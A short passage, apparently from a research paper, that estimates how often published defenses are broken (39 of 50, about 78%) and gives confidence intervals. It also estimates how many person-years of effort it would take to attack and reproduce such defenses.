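The raw break rate is 39 of 50, or 78%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the literature gives 83%, plus or minus roughly 10 points. If the attackers had found 90% of the planted flaws, the estimated failure rate would be 92%. The figures for single groups are much less precise. A rate of six breaks out of ten has an interval of 26–88%, so this sample could not establish whether prominent defenses fail less often than obscure ones.

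Attacking 50 defenses at the pace of the thirteen breaks of 2020 would take about two and a half person-years, plus time to rebuild those without code. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), the 2023 reproducibility study by Olszewski and colleagues took over eight person-years.
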